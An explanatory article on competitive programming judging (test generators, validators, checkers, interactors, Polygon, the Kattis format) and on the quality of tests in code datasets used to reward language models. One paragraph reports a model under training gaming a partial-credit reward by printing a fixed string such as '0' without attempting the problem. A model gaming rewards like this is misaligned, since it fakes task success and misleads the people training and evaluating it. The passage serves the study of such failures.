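# Test generators, input validators and special judges in competitive programming data

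## What does an automatic judge need to decide that a program is correct?

In competitive programming, people write short programs under time pressure to solve precisely stated problems. Each problem statement gives the task, the format and maximum size of the input, the required output, and limits on running time and memory. Contestants submit their programs to an online judge, which runs them on hidden inputs and returns a verdict such as "accepted" or "wrong answer" without anyone reading the code. The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), a championship for university teams, and Codeforces, a website that holds regular rounds, both work this way.

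Contest problems are also convenient for training large language models because solutions can be marked automatically. Datasets such as CodeContests, TACO and APPS provide test inputs and expected outputs for each problem, which can be used to score a model's programs during training. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *CodeContests+* that the contest platforms do not release their own tests. The datasets therefore use substitutes, and judging with them can produce errors that the original tests would not.

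### One submission, from compiler to verdict

Topological sorting is a standard example. The input gives n tasks, numbered 1 to n, and m rules of the form "A before B". The program must print the tasks in any order that obeys every rule. The rules are guaranteed to contain no cycle, such as 1 before 2, 2 before 3 and 3 before 1, because no order could obey them all. If there are four tasks and the rules are 1 before 3, 2 before 3 and 3 before 4, the only correct outputs are "1 2 3 4" and "2 1 3 4".

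Suppose a contestant submits the textbook method, which counts, for each task, how many rules require another task to come first. The program prints a task whose count is zero, lowers the counts of the tasks that must come after it, and repeats until no tasks remain.

The judge first compiles the code, and if that fails, the submission never runs. Next, according to ICPC's *Judging Notes* (2025), the system starts a new instance of the program for each test case, gives it the input and collects its output. The judge stops a program that runs past the time limit. It also limits memory. The *Problem Package Format*, which the widely used judging system Kattis publishes for problem authors, lists 2,048 mebibytes as a typical default.

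For most problems, the judge then checks the program's output against one stored answer per input. ICPC requires an exact match, except that any run of spaces and line breaks counts as equal to any other. The default comparison at Kattis splits both texts into tokens, compares them pair by pair, and can allow a tolerance for decimal numbers, so that 3.14000000e-2 matches a stored answer of 0.0314.

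Last, the judge issues a single verdict. "Accepted" requires success on every test. The failures are "wrong answer", "time limit exceeded", "runtime error" for a crash, "compile error" and, on some systems, "memory limit exceeded" (ICPC counts running out of memory as a runtime error). By default, Kattis stops at the first failed test, so a program with the verdict "wrong answer" may also have been too slow on a later test.

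*RefineRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes judging with two functions. For test $k$, with input $i_k$ and stored answer $o_k$, an execution function gives the output, $\hat{o}_k = f(\text{program}, i_k)$, and a judgment function gives the status, $j_k = g(\hat{o}_k, o_k)$. The program solves the problem if and only if every $j_k$ is "accepted". This description fits most judging, but $g$ does not receive the input, so no function of this form can judge topological sorting. If the output is "2 1 3 4" and the stored answer is "1 2 3 4", the right verdict depends on whether the input requires 1 to come before 2.

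### The programs around the submission

So a judge needs more than a list of inputs and answers. Problem authors write several auxiliary programs, most of which run before any contestant submits a solution.

The tests come from a generator. A serious test of topological sorting might have 200,000 tasks. Nobody can type inputs of that size by hand, and MikeMirzayanov, the founder of Codeforces, gives this reason for using generators. A generator for this problem could take the number of tasks, the number of rules and a random seed. To avoid cycles, it can shuffle the tasks into a secret order, draw random pairs, and write each pair as a rule that points forward in that order. Other parameters can set the shape of the input, such as one long chain of rules or no rules.

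A validator then checks that each input meets the constraints in the statement. Here, the numbers must lie within their bounds, every rule must name two existing tasks, the format must be exact down to the spaces, and the rules must contain no cycle. The generator just described is designed never to produce a cycle, but the validator checks for one in case the generator has a bug. Contestants depend on the validator because their programs assume that every input meets the constraints.

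The expected outputs come from a reference solution, a program that the authors trust to be correct. They run it on every valid input and store what it prints. For topological sorting, the stored output is one valid order out of possibly very many. Ten tasks with no ordering constraints have 3,628,800 valid orders. Wang and colleagues use this problem to show why a dataset cannot list every correct answer.

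A checker, which contestants also call a special judge, solves that problem by testing the output against the input. Here it confirms that each number from 1 to n appears exactly once, records the position of each task, and checks that A comes before B in every rule. It doesn't need the stored order. Other checkers do need the reference solution's output. For example, if the problem asks for any shortest route, the checker needs the length of the shortest one. Problems with several correct outputs are common. Wang and colleagues put them at about a quarter of the problems on Codeforces, and He, Choi and colleagues (2025) found in *HARDTESTGEN* that 25.4% of the problems in their dataset needed a special judging function.

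In interactive problems, part of the input is hidden, and the program must get it by sending queries to a judge program called an interactor. *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the classic example of a guessing game, in which the program proposes numbers and the interactor replies "higher" or "lower". In an interactive version of topological sorting, the program would receive only the number of tasks. It would send queries such as "must 5 come before 9?", up to some maximum, and then print an order. ICPC warns teams that the interactor may be adversarial, adapting the input to what the submission has printed so far, so a submission can't rely on lucky guesses.

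### From verdict to reward

Reinforcement learning turns the verdict into a number. The model writes a group of programs for the same problem, the judge runs each of them, and the training algorithm makes the programs that scored above the group's average more probable and the others less so. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, sampled 16 programs per problem. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), one of the two algorithms they tested, program $i$ with reward $r_i$ pushes the model with a strength of

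$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards (a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero).

The usual reward is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. He et al. use these values, while Wang et al. use +1 and −1. The choice makes no practical difference because normalization removes both the offset and the scale. If 4 of 16 programs pass, each of the four gets about +1.73 and each of the twelve failures about −0.58. A correct program that the judge rejects by mistake gets the same −0.58 as one that fails every test.

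When no program in the group passes, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Li and colleagues compared this reward with one based on the share of tests passed, which can still distinguish between programs that fail. They used three models of 4 to 7 billion parameters and held the other settings fixed. Rewarding the pass rate changed the chance that a single attempt solves a test problem by between −2.2 and +0.3 percentage points, depending on the model and algorithm, and lowered the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds by 1.7 to 2.3 points. They explain that passing most of the tests is a poor sign that a program is close to correct. A brute-force shortcut can pass many tests, and a program with one small mistake may pass few.

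Partial credit can also reward programs that don't attempt the problem. In *Agnostics* (2025), a project on training models to write code in less common programming languages, the experimenters gave a reward of 0.2 to any program that ran without crashing but printed a wrong answer. The model began to write programs that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0", which was enough to get the 0.2.

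The evidence is mixed. *PaCoRe* (2026), a work on parallel reasoning, reports that a reward based on pass rates significantly outperformed a binary one in its own training runs. The comparison appears in a discussion of machine-made tests, and the quality of the tests may be part of the reason. If a problem has 100 tests and one of them wrongly fails a correct program, the program loses all of a binary reward but only about 1% of a pass-rate reward. If each test had a 1% chance of being faulty in this way, and the faults were independent, only 37% of problems with 100 tests would be free of them. Real faults probably cluster, since one buggy generator spoils many tests of the same problem, so the true share of clean problems would be higher.

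### Two kinds of error and the measures built on them

A judge can accept a wrong submission, which is a false positive, or reject a correct one, which is a false negative. Researchers count these errors by running the judge on submissions already labeled correct or incorrect, usually by the contest's official verdict. Treating the official verdict as the truth means that mistakes in the official tests go undetected.

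Papers report different ratios of the same four counts. The table applies all of these ratios to two invented judges, each tested on 100 correct and 100 wrong submissions. The lax judge has weak tests, while the harsh judge has some invalid inputs and compares outputs too strictly.

| Measure | Calculation | Lax judge | Harsh judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, accepted (true positives, TP) | count | 98 | 60 |
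| Correct, rejected (false negatives, FN) | count | 2 | 40 |
| Wrong, accepted (false positives, FP) | count | 40 | 2 |
| Wrong, rejected (true negatives, TN) | count | 60 | 98 |
| True positive rate, also called recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 98% | 60% |
| False negative rate | FN / (TP + FN) | 2% | 40% |
| True negative rate | TN / (TN + FP) | 60% | 98% |
| False positive rate | FP / (TN + FP) | 40% | 2% |
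| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 71% | 97% |
| Consistency | (TP + TN) / all | 79% | 79% |

The two judges have the same consistency but opposite faults, so consistency alone doesn't show whether a judge tends to accept wrong programs or reject correct ones. Zhou and colleagues report the false positive and false negative rates alongside it. In their larger comparison, half of the submissions were correct, so consistency is 100% minus the mean of the two error rates. Error rates of 3.7% and 14.1% give a consistency of 91.1%. In their other set, only a quarter of the submissions were correct, so the false positive rate affects consistency three times as much as the false negative rate.

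Wang and colleagues report true positive and true negative rates, as does *CodeContests-O* (2026), a later attempt to improve the same dataset. *CodeHacker* (2026), a paper on generating tests that break faulty submissions, reports both rates and the share of test inputs that satisfy the problem's constraints.

He and colleagues prefer precision and recall. Recall is another name for the true positive rate, but precision also depends on who wrote the submissions. If the lax judge receives 1,000 submissions of which only 100 are correct, as might happen with a weak model on hard problems, it accepts 98 correct programs and 360 wrong ones. Its precision falls from 71% to 21% with the same tests. Precision also varied in real data. On the hardest problems in He and colleagues' evaluation, their tests had a precision of 55.9% on programs by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 82.4% on programs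 by GPT-4o. The mix of right and wrong programs is probably not the only reason, since He and colleagues also suspect that weaker programmers more often write code that is correct but slow.

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), the DeepMind paper that introduced CodeContests, gives "false positive rates" for several datasets. He and colleagues cite a figure of this kind for APPS, saying that 60% of the programs that pass its tests are wrong. That figure is a share of the accepted programs (100% minus precision), so it isn't comparable with a false positive rate from the table.

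### Which missing part causes which error

Weak inputs let wrong programs through. Suppose the generator for the task-ordering problem does not shuffle the task numbers, so every rule puts a lower-numbered task before a higher-numbered one. A program that ignores the rules and prints 1, 2, 3 and so on up to n will pass every test. If the inputs are all small, programs that are too slow can also pass. A program that rereads the full list of rules before printing each task runs quickly with 20 tasks, but with 200,000 tasks and as many rules it needs 40 billion steps. The AlphaCode paper calls a correct but inefficient program that passes this way a "slow positive".

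An invalid input mostly harms correct programs. Suppose an invalid test contains the cycle 1 before 2, 2 before 3, 3 before 1. The textbook program from earlier finds no task it can start with and prints nothing. Another program, which uses a different method and never checks for cycles, prints all three tasks in some order. Both programs are correct on every input the statement allows. If the judge compares outputs with a stored answer, it rejects any program whose output differs from the reference solution's. If it uses a proper checker, it rejects both programs and the reference solution.

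Wang and colleagues warn that incorrect tests can also produce false positives, though less directly. When a submission must pass every test, adding a test can never turn a rejection into an acceptance. False positives appear when bad inputs replace good ones that would have caught a bug.

Rigid comparison also rejects correct programs, and for the ten unrelated tasks it rejects nearly all of them, because a program would match the stored order only by coincidence. As long as the stored answers are right, it accepts no additional wrong programs. Replacing it with a checker removes those rejections, but the checker is also a program, and its bugs can make it reject correct outputs or accept wrong ones. For example, a checker that only looks for a B printed before its A will accept an empty output.

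## How do contest organisers prepare a problem?

Contest organisers expect their own programs to contain bugs, and even the reference solution may be wrong, so they write several programs that should agree and investigate every disagreement. *A Proposal for a Task Preparation Process* (Diks, Kubica and colleagues, 2008) describes the routine that the Polish Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for high-school students, had developed over more than 15 years, and proposes it for any programming contest. Major contests still follow its principles, according to *Pisek* (Mareš and Skýpala, 2025), which presents the preparation tool used for the Czech national olympiad. In Mareš and Skýpala's experience, the process goes wrong most often when problem authors rush last-minute changes.

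### The order of work

Organisers start with the statement and its constraints. The constraints determine which algorithms will pass. In the task-ordering problem, a program that rereads every rule before printing each task is too slow if the limits are 200,000 tasks and 200,000 rules. If both limits were 1,000, it would need only a million steps and would pass easily.

The organisers then collect several correct solutions, preferably written by different people and in different languages. One becomes the reference solution, and the organisers check it against the others, since two people who work separately seldom make the same mistake. Mareš and Skýpala recommend testing a solution in every language contestants may use, so that the time limit is fair to all of them. Problem authors often also write a brute-force solution to compare results on small inputs.

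The organisers then write bad solutions on purpose. Some contain mistakes they guess contestants will make, and others are correct but too slow. If any of these solutions passes every test, either the tests or the checker is too weak.

After that, the problem setters write the generator, the validator and, where several outputs are right, the checker. They type a few small tests by hand and list the rest in a script, with one generator command per test. According to the *Introduction* in the documentation of tcframe, a C++ framework for test generation, constraints often change while a problem is under development, and with a generator the setter only has to correct the bound and run it again. In tcframe, the setter declares the constraints in the same file as the tests, and the framework rejects any test that breaks them. This saves writing a validator, although a separate validator written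 by a second person may catch a constraint that the generator's author misread.

The authors now run every solution on every test and compare the verdicts with the ones they expected. Finally, people who did not write the problem try to solve it. Kattis credits these testers separately, for work such as providing a solution or reviewing the statement. Testers can find errors that all of the authors' programs share. For example, if the statement doesn't specify whether the same rule may appear twice and every author assumes that it can't, their programs will agree and the gap will go unnoticed until a tester asks about it.

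### testlib

The auxiliary programs share many tasks, such as reading numbers from text, checking them against bounds and reporting what is wrong. Most authors on Codeforces handle these with testlib, a single-file C++ library by Mike Mirzayanov. According to OI Wiki, an online handbook for olympiad programmers, it was ported from an older Pascal version in 2005.

A program that uses testlib begins by declaring its role as a generator, validator, checker or interactor. The reading functions are the same in each role, but how they treat the text depends on the role. In the sample programs that Ecosyste.ms' *Testlib* reproduces from the library's documentation, the checker skips all white space, while the validator accepts only one integer between 1 and 100, then a line break, then the end of the file. MikeMirzayanov asks authors to make validators as strict as possible about spaces, line ends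 and leading zeros. A stray space at the end of a line makes no difference to most C++ programs but can crash a correct Python program that splits each line at the spaces.

Generators need random numbers that anyone can reproduce. A testlib generator computes its seed from the text of the command that starts it, so the same command always produces the same test. A script for the task-ordering problem might contain these lines:

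```
gen -n 10 -m 0
gen -n 200000 -m 199999 -shape chain -shuffle no
gen -n 200000 -m 200000 -shape random -shuffle yes a
gen -n 200000 -m 200000 -shape random -shuffle yes b
```

The letters at the end of the last two lines only change the seed, so the two lines produce different tests of the same kind.

This works only if the random numbers are the same on every machine. In a comment in the library's source code, Mirzayanov (2005) tells problem authors to use testlib's own shuffle and random functions instead of the standard ones, because their results are the same with any C++ compiler. Years later he added automated tests for the library, one of which checks that the random number generator still behaves the same way. A change in the generator would silently alter the tests that every old script produces.

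A generator can also ignore its seed by mistake, so that tests meant to differ are identical. Mareš and Skýpala's tool checks for this by running the generator with different seeds and comparing the files. The check can raise a false alarm when inputs are very short, but Mareš and Skýpala report that this is rare.

### Polygon and the table of verdicts

Authors prepare all Codeforces rounds on Polygon, a website open to anyone. It keeps the statement, the programs and the test script together, and records each version so that co-authors can see and undo changes. The authors label each solution with the result they expect, such as "correct", "wrong answer" or "time limit exceeded". Polygon then runs the chosen solutions on the tests and shows the results in a table, with the running time and memory for each run.

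For the task-ordering problem, with the small example from earlier as test 1 and the first three lines of the script as tests 2 to 4, the table would look like this:

| Test | Counting method | Prints 1 to n | Rereads all rules | Omits tasks that no rule mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Authors' label* | *correct* | *wrong answer* | *time limit exceeded* | *wrong answer* |
| 1. Four tasks, three rules | accepted | accepted | accepted | accepted |
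| 2. Ten tasks, no rules | accepted | accepted | accepted | wrong answer |
| 3. One long chain, numbered in order | accepted | accepted | too slow | accepted |
| 4. Random rules, shuffled numbers | accepted | wrong answer | too slow | wrong answer |

The results in every column match its label. Without test 4, the program that prints 1 to n would pass every test despite its label, so the organisers would know they still needed a test with shuffled numbers.

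The table can also expose a bad checker. The program in the last column prints nothing on test 2 and leaves out some tasks on test 4, but it never puts two tasks in the wrong order. The faulty checker that only looks for a B printed before its A would therefore mark the whole column "accepted". Stronger inputs wouldn't help, and the problem's authors would have to look at the checker.

Authors can also test the validator and checker directly. Fefer_Ivan, one of Polygon's developers, announced a tool for this in a Codeforces post and explained that authors often neglected such tests. Those who did test their validators ran them by hand or temporarily added an invalid test to the problem. Nobody saved these trials, so a co-author couldn't see them or repeat them after changing the program.

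With the new tool, a validator test is an input with the expected answer "valid" or "invalid". For the task-ordering problem, invalid inputs could include a cycle, a rule that names task n+1 and a line with a trailing space. A checker test has four parts: an input, a contestant's output, the stored answer and the expected verdict. An empty output with the expected verdict "wrong answer" would catch the faulty checker. Polygon stores these tests with the problem and warns the author if a validator or custom checker has none. Fefer_Ivan adds that validators matter more on Codeforces than elsewhere because contestants there can submit inputs to break other people's programs, and the validator must approve each input first.

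Authors write such tests for the mistakes they can imagine. Mareš and Skýpala's tool also runs custom checkers on many randomly altered copies of the sample outputs, and they report that this often crashes checkers that parse the contestant's output carelessly.

### The package format of Kattis and the ICPC

Outside Codeforces, many contests store problems in the format that Kattis publishes. Each problem is a single folder with a fixed layout, so any judging system that supports the format can load it. Kattis' *Changelog* (2025) lists 2025-09 as the newest version of the format. ICPC contests have been slower to change. When the new version was still a draft, ICPC's *Problem Package Format Specification* advised problem setters for official contests to assume support for only a restricted subset of the older one.

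In this format the label on a solution is the name of the folder that holds it. The draft of the new version defines six such folders:

| Folder | Required result |
|---|---|
| accepted | accepted on every test |
| wrong_answer | a wrong answer on at least one test, and otherwise accepted |
| time_limit_exceeded | too slow on at least one test, and otherwise accepted |
| run_time_error | a crash on at least one test, and otherwise accepted |
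| brute_force | never a wrong answer, but too slow or a crash on at least one test |
| rejected | any failure on at least one test |

These requirements are stricter than "this program should fail". If a program in the wrong_answer folder fails only because it crashes, that doesn't show that the tests catch the intended mistake. Authors can also set requirements for parts of the test data, for example that a program must solve every test in one group and run out of time on at least one test in another. The system also derives the time limit from the running times of the accepted and slow solutions.

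Organisers test the validators in a similar way. The format has a folder for invalid inputs, and at least one input validator must reject each of them. Another folder holds wrong outputs. The output validator, which is Kattis' name for a checker, must reject each one but accept the stored answer for the same input. Without the second condition, a checker that rejected everything would pass.

Validators report their decision through an exit code, the number a program returns to the operating system when it ends. An input validator returns 42 if the input is valid and any other number if it could not confirm this. An output validator returns 42 for a correct output and 43 for a wrong one. If it returns any other code, including 0, the usual code for success, the system must treat the validator as broken and alert the organisers. Kattis chose unusual numbers because crashes produce the common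 ones. For example, a Java program that fails with an unhandled exception returns 1, so if 1 meant "wrong answer", a bug in the output validator would look like a mistake by the contestant.

Testlib follows the ordinary convention that a validator returns a nonzero code only for an illegal input, so a standard testlib validator copied unchanged into a Kattis package would appear to reject every valid test. Someone who collects problems from several sources has to handle such differences before any of the judges will work.

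How thoroughly a package checks its own tests still depends on the problem's authors. The minimum is a metadata file, a statement, one secret test, one accepted solution and an input validator. Generators and wrong solutions are optional. The example problem in Kattis' *Directory structure*, heightprofile, goes well beyond the minimum. It has four accepted solutions in Java and C++, attributed to four people in the file names, and three input validators, all of which must approve every input.

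### The olympiad, and wrong programs that scored well

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the world championship for high-school students, gives partial credit. Each task is worth 100 points, which the organisers now divide among subtasks. A subtask might limit the input to 1,000 tasks, or to tasks with at most one rule. Contestants earn its points by solving every test in it, so a slow program can still score. Labelling a solution just "correct" or "wrong" is therefore too coarse. Mareš and Skýpala's tool lets problem-setters record an expected result for each subtask. It can also check that, for every subtask, some solution solves it and all the easier ones but fails all the harder ones.

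The IOI used to award points for each test separately. In *On the Suitability of Programming Tasks for Automated Evaluation*, Forišek (2006) searched all the tasks from the 2003, 2004 and 2005 olympiads for incorrect methods that were easy to find, easier to program than a correct one, and worth far too many points under those rules on the inputs used in the competition. He found such methods for four tasks, with scores of 45, 70, 80 and more than 90 points. He also cites a separate analysis of another task from 2004, which found that wrong programs had scored well and that some had received full marks.

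Forišek blamed the test data in two of his four tasks. One was a game with two heaps of tokens, in which a player may remove up to half of one heap and loses when unable to move. A wrong program that tried to make the heaps equal scored 70 points because the heaps in almost all the tests were already similar in size. It solved every large test and failed only a few small, handwritten ones. In the other task, according to the statement, half of the tests would have up to 80 points on the map, but half of them had at most 20, which was too few for complicated inputs.

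The other two tasks were bad choices, and for one of them no test data would have been good enough. *Farmer* asks for Q vertices in a graph made of separate cycles and lines, with as many edges between them as possible. If the cycles have more than Q vertices in total, the answer is always Q or Q−1. In that case, Forišek's program chose between the two with equal probability. Its expected score is at least 50 points on any set of tests, and it was 90 on the tests used in the contest.

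The task *Artemis* asks for a rectangle that contains exactly T of the given points. Forišek's brute-force search scored 80 points by stopping just before the time limit and printing the best rectangle it had found. Some contestants submitted a correct algorithm that was a little slower than the intended one and scored about 40, partly because the organisers had increased the number of input points to defeat one brute-force program they knew about. Other brute-force programs still scored well after the change.

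These scores don't translate directly into false positives. When a submission must pass every test, as in the ICPC and in most training rewards, the programs with 45, 70 and 80 points all fail, and the coin-flipping one passes only by luck. A reward based on the share of tests passed is closer to the old IOI scoring, and would give them all high rewards. The study is also 20 years old, so organisers have had time to learn from it. But Forišek could report only the weaknesses he found, so the real number in those three years may have been higher.

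He also gave an example of a wrong program that even an all-or-nothing judge would almost certainly accept. The program counts how often a short text occurs in a long one by comparing numerical fingerprints (hashes) of the texts instead of their letters. This method is incorrect because two different texts can have the same fingerprint, but that almost never happens by chance. The problem's author can't prepare an input that makes it happen without knowing how the program computes its fingerprints, and can't know this in advance if the program picks part of the formula at random each time it runs.

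Forišek's last argument is that no efficient method is known that always tells correct programs from wrong ones. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether any combination of true and false values for a logical formula's n variables makes the formula true, and nobody knows a method that solves it quickly in all cases. For any such formula, a few lines can be added to a correct solution so that it reads the first n bits of the input as values for the variables and prints a wrong answer if they make the formula true. The altered program is wrong exactly when such a combination exists. A judge that could always decide quickly whether a program is correct would therefore also solve satisfiability quickly.

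### What outsiders can see

Anyone can repeat Forišek's exercise, because the IOI publishes its test data after the contest, as do the ICPC World Finals and AtCoder, a large Japanese contest site. Codeforces does not release its test files. After a round, it shows the tests next to each judged submission but cuts off the long ones, which are usually the ones that catch slow programs. The earlier remark by Wang and colleagues that platforms keep their tests private is truer of Codeforces than of the olympiads.

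In the Kattis format, test data is for the judges only unless the organisers decide otherwise. A package can include a licence and an embargo date, before which nobody may publish it. If the authors don't choose a licence, it defaults to "unknown", which in practice means others can't use the problem.

Someone who copies a problem from a contest website gets the statement, the limits, a few sample tests and perhaps some of the hidden ones. Even a full set of input and output files does not include the checker, and nobody can use a new seed to produce more tests of the same kind without the generator script.

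A careful reader can replace a lost validator, because the problem statement gives the constraints. Lost wrong solutions, which were written deliberately, are harder to replace because they show which mistakes the problem setters had thought of. Codeforces shows contestants' submissions with their verdicts, and these can partly take their place. They don't help with mistakes that the original tests missed, because programs with those mistakes are labelled "accepted".

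## Where do the tests in training datasets come from?

The first large datasets used the tests that contest websites show publicly. For *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (2021), Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues collected 10,000 problems from sites such as Codeforces, Kattis, AtCoder and Codewars. They wrote a separate parser for each site and gathered 232,421 human solutions and 131,777 tests.

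APPS has 5,000 training problems and 5,000 test problems. The test problems average 21.2 tests each, but the training problems average only about five, and many of those are just the examples printed in the problem statement. *TACO* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2023), which introduces a later dataset that reuses the APPS problems, reports that most APPS problems have only one or two sets of tests. If a problem's only possible answers are "YES" and "NO", a program that guesses at random passes two tests a quarter of the time.

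Hendrycks and colleagues knew of this risk and checked for it by hand. They read the programs that GPT-Neo, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, had written for every problem with two or three tests that it passed. With two tests, 8 of the 12 accepted programs were wrong, and with three tests, 1 of 6 was. They reported a false positive rate below 1% because they divided the 8 by the 886 two-test problems that the model hadn't actually solved. But reinforcement learning would reward all 18 accepted programs, and half of them were wrong.

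They also assumed that APPS has no false negatives, since its tests come from websites with many users. The tests may well be sound, but APPS has no checkers for problems with several correct answers.

### Mutating the visible tests

CodeContests, the dataset DeepMind built for its code-writing system AlphaCode, also started from crawled tests. DeepMind scraped Codeforces and added problems from two older datasets. Codeforces cuts off tests at about 400 characters, so a crawled test for the task-ordering problem can contain fewer than 100 rules.

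They made additional tests by mutation, which means making small random changes to existing inputs. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* describes the procedure, which runs separately for each problem:

1. Take an existing input and change it, for example by flipping bits in a binary input, raising or lowering integers, or swapping and replacing characters in a string.
2. Run 30 correct human solutions on the new input.
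3. If all 30 print the same output, keep the input and store that output as the expected answer. Otherwise, discard the input.
4. Stop after 200 new tests or 10 hours of processor time.

The second and third steps replace the problem authors' reference solution, which outsiders rarely have. They are also the only protection against invalid inputs, because the random changes ignore the problem's constraints. In the small example with four tasks, a mutation could turn "3 before 4" into "3 before 5", which names a task that doesn't exist. Correct programs often crash or disagree on an invalid input, and the procedure then discards it, but sometimes they all agree and the invalid test stays. In *CodeContests+*, Wang and colleagues identify such tests as one of the main causes of wrong verdicts in CodeContests.

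The agreement rule also discards good inputs. Two correct programs for the task-ordering problem may print different orders, so the remaining inputs are mostly those with only one possible order.

The procedure can also discard the most useful inputs. Some of the 30 "correct" solutions may contain rare bugs that the official tests missed. If a new input triggers one of these bugs, the solutions disagree and the procedure discards the input. If a tricky input has an independent 5% chance of breaking each solution, all 30 will agree on the right answer only 21% of the time. A majority vote would keep more of these inputs, but it would sometimes store a wrong answer.

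To measure the effect, the researchers examined one accepted program for each of 50 problems that a 1-billion-parameter version of AlphaCode had solved. With only the scraped tests, 62% of the accepted programs were wrong. Adding the mutated tests and removing the most weakly tested problems reduced this to 4% and raised the average number of tests per problem from 12.4 to 203.7. The share of programs that were either wrong or too slow fell less, from 88% to 46%, probably because mutated inputs are about as short as the originals.

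The 4% false positive rate comes from two programs out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be between 0.5% and 14%. It was also measured on the validation set, 117 problems kept out of training. Those problems have 190 mutated tests each on average, compared with 79 for the 13,328 training problems. Validation and test problems also had to have at least five tests and at least two different expected outputs, but training problems did not. False positives are therefore probably more common in the training set, which later projects used for rewards.

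### Inputs written by a language model

TACO has 26,443 problems. About 30% were new, and the rest came from APPS, CodeContests or both. To get more tests, Li, Fu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write inputs. As in CodeContests, they ran 30 correct solutions on each input and kept the input if the outputs agreed.

A language model can read the problem statement, so its tests can take some account of the constraints and of which cases might be difficult. They can still break a constraint, and TACO has no validator to check for this. The larger problem is that a model cannot directly write out very large tests, such as Wang and colleagues' example of a graph with a million vertices. If the graph is connected, it has at least 999,999 edges, and listing them takes about 14 million characters. A short generator program could produce the same file in seconds.

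Li, Fu and colleagues aimed for at least 200 tests per problem because the AlphaCode paper had found few false positives at about that number. Their test set of 1,000 problems averages 202.3 tests per problem, but their training set averages 51.6. The number of tests is a poor guide to their quality, since 200 small inputs may all fail to catch the same slow program. The AlphaCode paper also warns that some problems can have few tests even when the average is high, and that some tests examine similar cases.

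TACO's solutions have a similar weakness. Li, Fu and colleagues found that some programs the contest sites had marked as correct were wrong or broke the time or memory limits. They ran the solutions to the newly crawled problems on the tests and removed those that failed. For the other 70% of problems, they kept the solutions from the older datasets without this check.

### Sources since 2024

*LiveCodeBench* (2024) is a benchmark of recent contest problems, meant for testing models rather than training them. Jain, Han and colleagues began with 511 problems, with 267 from AtCoder, 235 from LeetCode (a site for practising job-interview questions) and 9 from Codeforces. They used AtCoder's published tests directly. LeetCode doesn't release its tests, so they had GPT-4-Turbo write generators, which avoids the limit on input size. For some recent problems, they also collected tests that LeetCode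 had shown to users whose programs failed them. The benchmark had about 17 tests per problem. They left out problems that accept more than one answer to avoid the need for checkers.

LiveCodeBench's judging code was designed for a benchmark without problems that have multiple correct answers, but developers later used it to calculate rewards in training. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) used reinforcement learning to improve two small reasoning models and calculated the rewards with tools from the LiveCodeBench repository. Together AI, a cloud computing company, reports that its local sandbox for training uses the same evaluation code.

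SYNTHETIC-1, a collection from the company PrimeIntellect, is much larger, with over 1.4 million tasks in mathematics, programming and software engineering according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025). Its contest problems come from APPS, CodeContests, Codeforces and TACO, and its tests for those problems come from them too. These sources overlap heavily. Li, Fu and colleagues found 3,392 problems shared by APPS and CodeContests, and TACO includes problems from both datasets.

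The Codeforces dataset from open-r1, Hugging Face's project to openly reproduce the DeepSeek-R1 reasoning model, includes the official tests that Codeforces shows in full. It marks problems where some tests are cut off and adds generated tests to fill the gaps. It also includes generated checkers for problems with several right answers.

The IOI's published test data has no such gaps. The survey describes a dataset with the official inputs, outputs and checkers from the 2020 to 2024 contests, but it is too small to train on alone. It lists 229 problems, though that number probably counts subtasks, since the olympiad sets only six tasks a year.

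Another way to get official verdicts is to submit programs to Codeforces, as the creators of some benchmarks have done. *AetherCode* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) objects that Codeforces forbids crawlers on its judging interface and limits how often anyone can submit. *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), on a ByteDance reasoning model, says that submitting in real time isn't feasible during reinforcement learning. ByteDance built a local set of tests and observed a "strong correlation" between its results and official verdicts, but the paper doesn't give a number.

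AetherCode is a benchmark of 456 recent problems, mostly from ICPC contests and the rest from olympiads. A minority of these contests had published their tests, and Wang, Chen and colleagues used them. For the other problems, they had language models write a generator and a validator, using the method from CodeContests+, and human reviewers corrected the validators. They also collected more than 30,000 human solutions, including at least 5 correct and 20 incorrect ones per problem.

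The automatic tests rejected 89.9% of the incorrect solutions. The team then recruited 67 competitive programmers to write tests against the rest. Reviewers with at least three ICPC gold medals each added missing cases and wrote more wrong and slow programs to check the tests. Experts also reviewed the checkers. The final tests accepted every collected correct solution and rejected every incorrect one.

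These perfect scores don't show how accurate the tests would be on new programs, because the experts wrote the tests to defeat those specific wrong solutions. Five correct solutions are also too few to reliably expose a bad judge, since one that wrongly rejected 20% of correct programs would still accept all five about a third of the time. Even so, AetherCode has the most carefully made tests of the collections in the table, but its method would be expensive to repeat for the tens of thousands of problems in a training set.

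| Collection | Where the tests come from | Validators | Checkers | Original time limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | Crawled from contest sites | No | No | No |
| CodeContests | Crawled, plus mutated inputs | No | No | Yes |
| TACO | Crawled or inherited, plus inputs written by GPT-4 | No | No | For newly crawled Codeforces and CodeChef problems |
| LiveCodeBench | Official for AtCoder, mostly generators by GPT-4-Turbo for LeetCode | No | No, multiple-answer problems left out | No |
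| SYNTHETIC-1 (contest problems) | Inherited from APPS, CodeContests, Codeforces and TACO | None of its own | None of its own | Unclear |
| open-r1 Codeforces | Official where shown in full, plus generated | Unclear | Yes, generated | Yes |
| AetherCode | Official where published, otherwise generators and experts | Yes, corrected by people | Yes, reviewed by experts | Yes |

Training sets still reuse the older problems but often replace the tests. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) starts from CodeContests+, finds its roughly 100 tests per problem too similar, and increases the number to about 200, with more variety. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training a language model, uses roughly 29,000 coding problems. Some come from EvolveCoder, a collection of rewritten problems from TACO, APPS, Codeforces and other sources, with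 new tests designed to be difficult.

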